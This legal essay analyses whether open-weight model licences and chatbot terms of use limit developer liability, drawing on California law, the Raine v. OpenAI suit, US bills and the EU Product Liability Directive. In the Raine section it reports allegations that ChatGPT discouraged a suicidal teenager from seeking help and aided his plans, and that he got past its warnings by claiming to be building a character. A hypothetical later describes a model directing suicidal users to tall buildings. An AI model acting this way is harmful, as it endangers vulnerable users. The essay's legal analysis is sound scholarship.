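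Liu (2025), writing for a unanimous court in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, disagreed. He reasoned that the legislature did not mean to let people set in advance how much they would owe for deliberately harming someone. The manufacturer had asked for a case-by-case approach because two businesses had bargained over the clause, but the court rejected that too. A clause that caps damages for wilful injury at $100 is therefore no more enforceable than one that excludes them entirely, and the rule protects companies as well as consumers.

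The ruling has limits that matter to a releaser. A business may still limit its liability for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one, if it broke no independent duty. Few releasers will have wilfully injured anyone, and plaintiffs are more likely to allege carelessness, which *Tunkl* still governs. Section 1668's reference to violations of law may help plaintiffs more, because the section covers such violations "whether willful or negligent". Liu cites an earlier decision in which a court used that reference to strike down a ban on all damages for breaches of statute. If a releaser broke a safety statute that gives injured people a claim, a California court could disregard the licence on that ground, but the plaintiff would have to identify the statute.

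### How OpenAI used its terms in *Raine*

The best-known attempt to use such terms against a dead user's family involves a hosted service. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. The family says the chatbot discouraged him from seeking help and helped with his plans.

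In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI relied on its terms of use in two ways, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company argued that Adam had misused the service, since the terms barred under-18s from using it without a parent's consent and prohibited using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also cited the "Limitation of liability" provision, in which users acknowledge that they use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and will not treat its output as a sole source of truth.

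Other parts of the answer did not depend on a contract. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, and that it had not caused his death. The company also invoked Section 230, a federal statute that largely shields online platforms from liability for content that other people provide.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He said the company had rushed the model to market without full testing and had twice changed the model's rules to require it to engage in discussions of self-harm. According to the lawsuit, Adam easily got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, such as that he was building a character.

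The limitation clause looks like the legally weaker of OpenAI's two contractual points. Under *Vandermark*, it should not affect the strict liability claims if ChatGPT is a product. It could affect the negligence claims, but Adam was a minor, and section 6710 may let his representatives cancel the agreement. OpenAI also argues that he lacked the required parental consent, which makes it harder to argue that the terms bound him.

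Adam's parents sue both as his successors and for themselves. As successors, they bring claims that he would have had, so terms binding him could bind them. Their own claims raise a separate question. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a California appeal court considered the death of a 19-year-old student diver who had signed a release. It held that he could not give up his parents' wrongful death claim, but that the diving school could still argue in its defence that he had accepted the risk of its negligence. Relatives can thus lose a claim because of a document they never signed, though in *Madison* the person who signed it was an adult.

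OpenAI could argue misuse even if a judge found its terms unenforceable. A defendant may always argue that the injured person's own conduct contributed to the harm, and a jury could still read the terms as a warning. The family would then ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen the misuse and designed its product to guard against it.

No court appears to have ruled on the terms-of-use defence in the OpenAI cases by early December 2026. *Raine* is one of the suits coordinated in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a judge had granted coordination of 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge took over. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December.

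Eight state attorneys general also filed complaints against OpenAI in October, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). By the reasoning of *Waffle House*, a user's agreement with OpenAI should not stop a state from enforcing its own law.

A company that wants to rely on its terms must first show that the user had fair notice of them. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports a federal judge's finding that the sign-up and chat screens for Grok, xAI's chatbot, did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. The clause in dispute governed where users could sue and did not limit liability, but the notice requirement is the same. A developer that releases model weights with its terms in a text file has no sign-up screen, although someone who downloads model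 files is more likely to expect a licence.

### Hosted terms and weights licences compared

OpenAI's "sole risk" wording closely resembles the sentence in Apache's section 7 under which users assume the risks of exercising the licence. But a hosted service usually deals directly with the person who gets hurt, so its terms might bind them. A weights licence mostly binds developers and businesses, whose customers never see it. The injured person is therefore more often not a party to a weights licence, and the clause is useless against them.

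If the injured person did download the model, the releaser has a somewhat better case than OpenAI on the *Tunkl* factors. It charged nothing and had no control over the conversation, so it could not have watched for signs of distress or interrupted. But the MIT and Apache licences contain no rules on self-harm, age or medical use, so a releaser using them could not point to a broken rule as OpenAI did. Meta's Llama licences do incorporate a use policy.

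A ruling for OpenAI would therefore help a releaser only against its own users. Open-source decisions would help even less. *Jacobsen* was about copyright, so a releaser defending against an injury claim would have to draw on cases about skis, parachutes and hospitals.

### Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act

A bill before the US Congress, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), would settle much of this by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

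Section 201 would bar a developer's contract with a deployer from waiving rights, ruling out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limiting liability for harm that an AI system causes. It would apply the same ban to developers' and deployers' "terms and conditions". Language that breaks either rule would be unenforceable. The word "unreasonably" qualifies only limits on liability, so a waiver of rights would fail even if it were reasonable. A complete exclusion like those in the MIT and Apache licences would probably fail on either ground.

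Durbin and Hawley's own summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes the second part as covering agreements with consumers. The bill's text is broader and refers to any terms and conditions relevant to an AI system. That would probably cover a licence file even if a court decided the licence was not a contract. The bill makes no exception for free or open-weight models.

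Section 201 would most help the man who ran the model at home, because his negligence claim would no longer depend on *Tunkl* or on his state's rules about wording. It would not help the triage patient, who was never subject to the licence. Its effect for the firm is less clear, because the bill counts financial injury as harm, but section 301 lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue and does not mention companies. The firm could perhaps cite section 201 if the releaser raised the licence in a state-law case, but the economic loss rule would still be an obstacle.

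The argument for section 201 is strongest for people who suffer bodily harm. They cannot negotiate a developer's terms and seldom read them, and a developer that can exclude liability by pasting in a paragraph has less reason to test its model. According to the bill's findings, product liability gives developers an incentive to make their systems safe. For users, section 201 would mainly extend the rule in section 18 of the *Restatement* from product liability to negligence.

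It is harder to justify between businesses, which can divide the risk by contract. A releaser that charges nothing also has no revenue from the model to cover such claims, and some releasers might publish less as a result. They also wouldn't know which limits a court would accept, at least until courts had interpreted the word "unreasonably".

Deployers might not benefit either. Under section 302, a deployer may have to be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, as a foreign laboratory or a student might be. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but may not get it, because a court could not make that developer pay the patient. A narrower rule that voided exclusions only for personal injury would address the strongest argument for the bill and still let businesses divide their financial losses as they choose.

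The bill would also apply to models that are already public. Under section 501, it would cover any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct, so a developer that released weights in 2024 relying on its licence could lose that protection with no way to recall the copies.

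## Is a developer liable in tort for a model it gave away?

The licence does not bind the triage patient, but she still needs a legal claim against the releaser. Under American law, she could sue in product liability or negligence. In product liability she sometimes does not have to prove carelessness, but the claim is available only if the model is a product and the releaser distributed it commercially. Negligence has neither requirement, but she must show that the releaser failed to take reasonable care.

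### Is a model a product?

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the chatbot app Character.AI, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas and expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

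That distinction makes the patient's case harder, because she was harmed by a wrong answer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeal court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be one. The triage tool looks more like failed software than a book, since clinics bought it to sort patients. The general model inside it is harder to classify, because its whole function is to produce text.

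Courts also disagree about whether ordinary software is a product. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Missouri appeal decision that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, and two California rulings from 2023 on social media platforms. A federal judge accepted that some of the platforms' design features could be products, while a state court held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey would choose between negligence, product liability and strict liability according to the setting, rather than apply one regime to all AI.

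Ramakrishnan has a further doubt about product liability, which focuses jurors on the finished product and often on whether a safer design was available. Training finds a model's weights by automated trial and error, so nobody designed most of its behaviour. If the patient's real complaint is that the releaser tested too little, asking jurors about the cost of "an alternative design" may confuse them. In a negligence case, they would consider how much testing a careful developer would have done.

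### Is a free release a commercial distribution?

Product liability can apply without a sale. Section 20 of the *Restatement*, the summary of case law whose section 18 overrides disclaimers, defines distributors to include businesses that provide products to promote their use "or some other commercial activity". A shampoo company that hands out free samples is a distributor under this definition.

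Ramakrishnan thinks that whether an open-weight release counts as a commercial distribution depends on the releaser's motive. Some companies give away a product that people use alongside one they sell, to raise demand for the paid product. A cloud provider, for example, might release a model because businesses will rent its computers to run it. Ramakrishnan thinks such a release is arguably, but not clearly, a commercial distribution. A release without commercial motives almost certainly is not one. Negligence law applies to both kinds of release, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds.

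Developers often have mixed motives for giving a model away. A developer trying to show that its licence is an enforceable contract might point to market share and reputation, which the court in *Jacobsen* counted as economic benefits. The patient could then cite the same benefits to show that the release was commercial.

Ramakrishnan defends the requirement of a commercial motive with the example of a hobbyist who downloads a defective model and puts it in an app for the public. The model tells users who show signs of suicidal intent where to find tall buildings. Product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, so dropping the requirement for the developer would also drop it for the hobbyist, who would then be liable for a defect he did not create. Courts could exempt him, but the more exceptions they made, the harder the law would be to predict.

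Unlike the hobbyist, the triage firm sells its tool, so if the tool is a product, the firm is liable for any defects in it, including those that came with the model.

### Negligence and the law of gifts

Choi argues that tort law gives no special protection to people who give things away. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a manufacturer that gives away or lends its goods in the course of business is as liable as if it had sold them. Massachusetts introduced immunity for charities in 1876 and about forty states followed, but most of them abandoned it from the 1940s onward. Liability insurance had become easier to get, and judges saw no reason why a good purpose should excuse a careless injury.

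Legislators then worried that businesses would stop donating food. California passed a statute protecting donors in 1977, and within ten years every state had one. None of these statutes gave complete immunity. California's does not cover gross negligence or wilful acts, and the federal Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996 has similar exceptions. The law of donated blood developed similarly. Hospitals could not reliably detect hepatitis, so nearly all states barred strict liability for infected blood, but patients could still sue for negligence.

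Choi concludes that people who donate code should be liable only if they are at fault, with a higher threshold than ordinary carelessness. The standard could be professional negligence, which compares developers' conduct with customary practice in their profession, or gross negligence. He would also require platforms that host code to take steps such as verifying contributors' identities and scanning for vulnerabilities. Hugging Face is the obvious equivalent for models. Choi extends the reasoning to open weights, and *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) argues that public benefit does not remove the usual reasons for requiring care.

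The history is good evidence against immunity. It is weaker support for a special threshold, because the food and blood rules come largely from statutes and no legislature appears to have passed an equivalent for AI models. Until one does, a court would probably apply ordinary negligence. The food statutes also provide little evidence about whether liability deters donors. Choi cites Cohen, who in 2006 found no documented lawsuit against a food donor before or after the federal act. A company that publishes a model to win customers is also more like the shampoo company than a food bank.

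The threshold for liability could decide the patient's case. Suppose the releaser never tested its model on medical questions. A jury might find this careless if the releaser had promoted the model for health uses, but would be unlikely to find it grossly negligent. Under a professional standard, the releaser could defend itself by showing that similar developers test no more than it did. The choice of standard would matter much less if the releaser had concealed bad test results.

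### The case for protecting releasers

Liability could also harm the public if it discourages developers from releasing their best open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that holding back these models would leave users dependent on a few firms' paid services. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) credits open models with increasing competition and argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication.

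Choi accepts part of the argument about free expression. He would create a safe harbour for researchers who share code for academic discussion, ideally on separate platforms. But courts have given code less protection where its function matters more than its expression, and a model that a firm can download and run in a clinic is plainly functional. The Abundance Institute prefers enforcement against concrete harms after they occur to restrictions in advance. Tort law works roughly that way, although the institute is discussing the misuse of AI tools.

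Courts, however, are awkward regulators because they act only after someone has been hurt, and different juries may disagree about how much testing is enough. They also cannot easily avoid the subject, since tort liability "always exists in the background" unless a law removes it (Hyperdimensional, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*). Ramakrishnan defends negligence but worries that liability may discourage developers from looking for dangers, because a record of worrying test results helps plaintiffs. He also wants regulation before release.

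Some proposals would replace the courts' discretion with statutory protection for developers. Hong Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems, while conceding that openness may increase misuse. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor uses their product to serve a client, provided they publish a model card and design specifications and do not act recklessly. If that covered the triage tool, the patient might have a claim only against her clinic.

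### What may protect a releaser more than its licence

The releaser's best defence against the patient's claim is probably the rule for suppliers of components. Under section 5 of the *Restatement*, a supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. Choi cites an analysis of the cases in which courts excused suppliers. In those cases, the component was a standard building block, generally safe and not designed for one type of product. Another company had adapted it, and the danger came from a specialised use.

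A general language model inside a triage tool fits that description well. The patient could reply that the model was itself defective because it gave dangerous medical answers wherever anyone used it, but occasional errors in a general-purpose model may not be enough. The patient could also argue that the releaser helped build the model into the tool. In *Garcia*, the judge let a component claim against Google proceed on allegations that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Sending engineers to help the firm adapt the model might count as such participation, but uploading a file does not.

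Choi objects to automatically exempting component suppliers, since those who maintain open-source code often know best how it fails. Some commentators would put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That is usually the firm for triage errors, because it knows how clinics use the tool and can test it on realistic cases. The developer that released the model is the more likely candidate when the flaw is hidden in the training data.

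The firm's changes to the model may also break the link between the releaser and the injury. The firm might have trained the model further on clinic records, written instructions for it or compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. Because the original weights are public, an expert can test whether those changes mattered by running the patient's symptoms through each version a thousand times. The releaser would have a strong defence if the firm's version rated the symptoms harmless 300 times and the original only twice, but not if the original did so 280 times.

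A developer that releases a model may still be liable when a criminal misuses it. Ramakrishnan explains that the general duty of care includes taking care not to enable a criminal to cause harm, though courts sometimes make exceptions. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and deliberate use by a killer. Releasing weights deliberately gives them to everyone, which makes some misuse easier to foresee, but unlike badly guarded anthrax, the release also benefits the public. The developer cannot use criminal misuse as a defence against the triage patient, because no criminal was involved.

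Victims of a crime may struggle to prove which model the criminal used. A hosted service can keep logs, but someone who runs downloaded weights may leave no record with the developer. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release the weights, which is the riskier option. The triage patient does not have this problem, because the firm knows which model it used.

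It is harder for her to prove that the releaser's carelessness caused the injury. If she claims that the releaser did too little testing, she must show that more testing would have led it to fix the model, add a safeguard or withhold the model. Weil, another legal scholar, sees this difficulty as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. He would also let a plaintiff reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. That might help a plaintiff more in a case about a tool sold for triage than in one about a general model released with warnings.

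### The 2026 proposals in Congress

The Trump administration now favours using legal liability to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Two proposals from October 2026 concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October as a discussion draft, a stage before formal introduction. The Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Nicholas Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A releaser's liability would depend largely on whether "developer" includes someone who published only the underlying model. A triage tool that only rates symptoms may not count as an agent.

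Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act is about hacking, so it would not help the triage patient. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This test would create uncertainty for developers who release their models, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and a court would have to decide whether removable safeguards are reasonable.

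### The EU Product Liability Directive

The patient would have a clearer claim in the European Union. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, and its explanatory recitals mention AI systems. She would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss, so the firm could not use it to recover its $2 million.

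The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The main protection for releasers is an exemption for free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Choi quotes recital 14, which says the purpose is "not to hamper innovation or research". The exemption does not cover a company that builds such software into a commercial product. If the releaser is exempt, only the triage firm is liable to the patient under the directive, even for a defect that was in the model when the firm downloaded it. If the releaser is not exempt and the model was defective, the patient can claim her full loss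 from either the releaser or the firm. The releaser would still have a defence if the defect came from the design of the firm's tool.

The directive recognises that a business can supply a product commercially even "free of charge". Under recital 14, posting software on an open repository is not commercial in itself, but supplying it in exchange for a price, or for personal data with limited exceptions, is. This leaves open how to treat a company that gives away a model's weights and sells hosted access to the same model. The recitals of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, treat an intention to monetise, for example through a platform that earns money from other services, as a sign of commercial activity. If courts borrow that approach, many corporate releases will fall outside the exemption, but university releases usually will not.

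Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve. The Apache and MIT licences grant those freedoms, but many developers publish a model's weights and keep the training code and data private. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat data, source code and model weights as separate elements of an AI system, and a court that did the same might find that weights alone do not fit the recital's description.

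Models released under custom licences are even less likely to qualify for the exemption. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence probably disqualifies a model, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission and prohibits some uses. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a licence with limits based on user numbers does not count as open source, although that law has its own definition of the term. A developer that adds restrictions to discourage misuse could therefore lose the exemption.

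Where the directive applies, article 15 prevents a contract from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person. The man who ran the model at home could then sue a developer that had released it in the course of business, even though he had accepted the Apache licence.

The clause may still matter between businesses. A firm that compensates the patient can seek a contribution under national law from a releaser that is also liable. The firm loses that right if it agreed to waive it and the releaser was a small enterprise (in EU law, one with fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover) when it placed the model on the market. Section 8 of the Apache licence might count as such a waiver, although it does not mention contribution. For larger releasers, the effect of the clause presumably depends on national law.

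Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into their own law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 that included the open-source exemption. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline the patient would have to rely on existing law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. States generally may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's, but they can, within limits, remove the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers who release models are likely to use that defence often, since even experts cannot fully predict how a model will behave.
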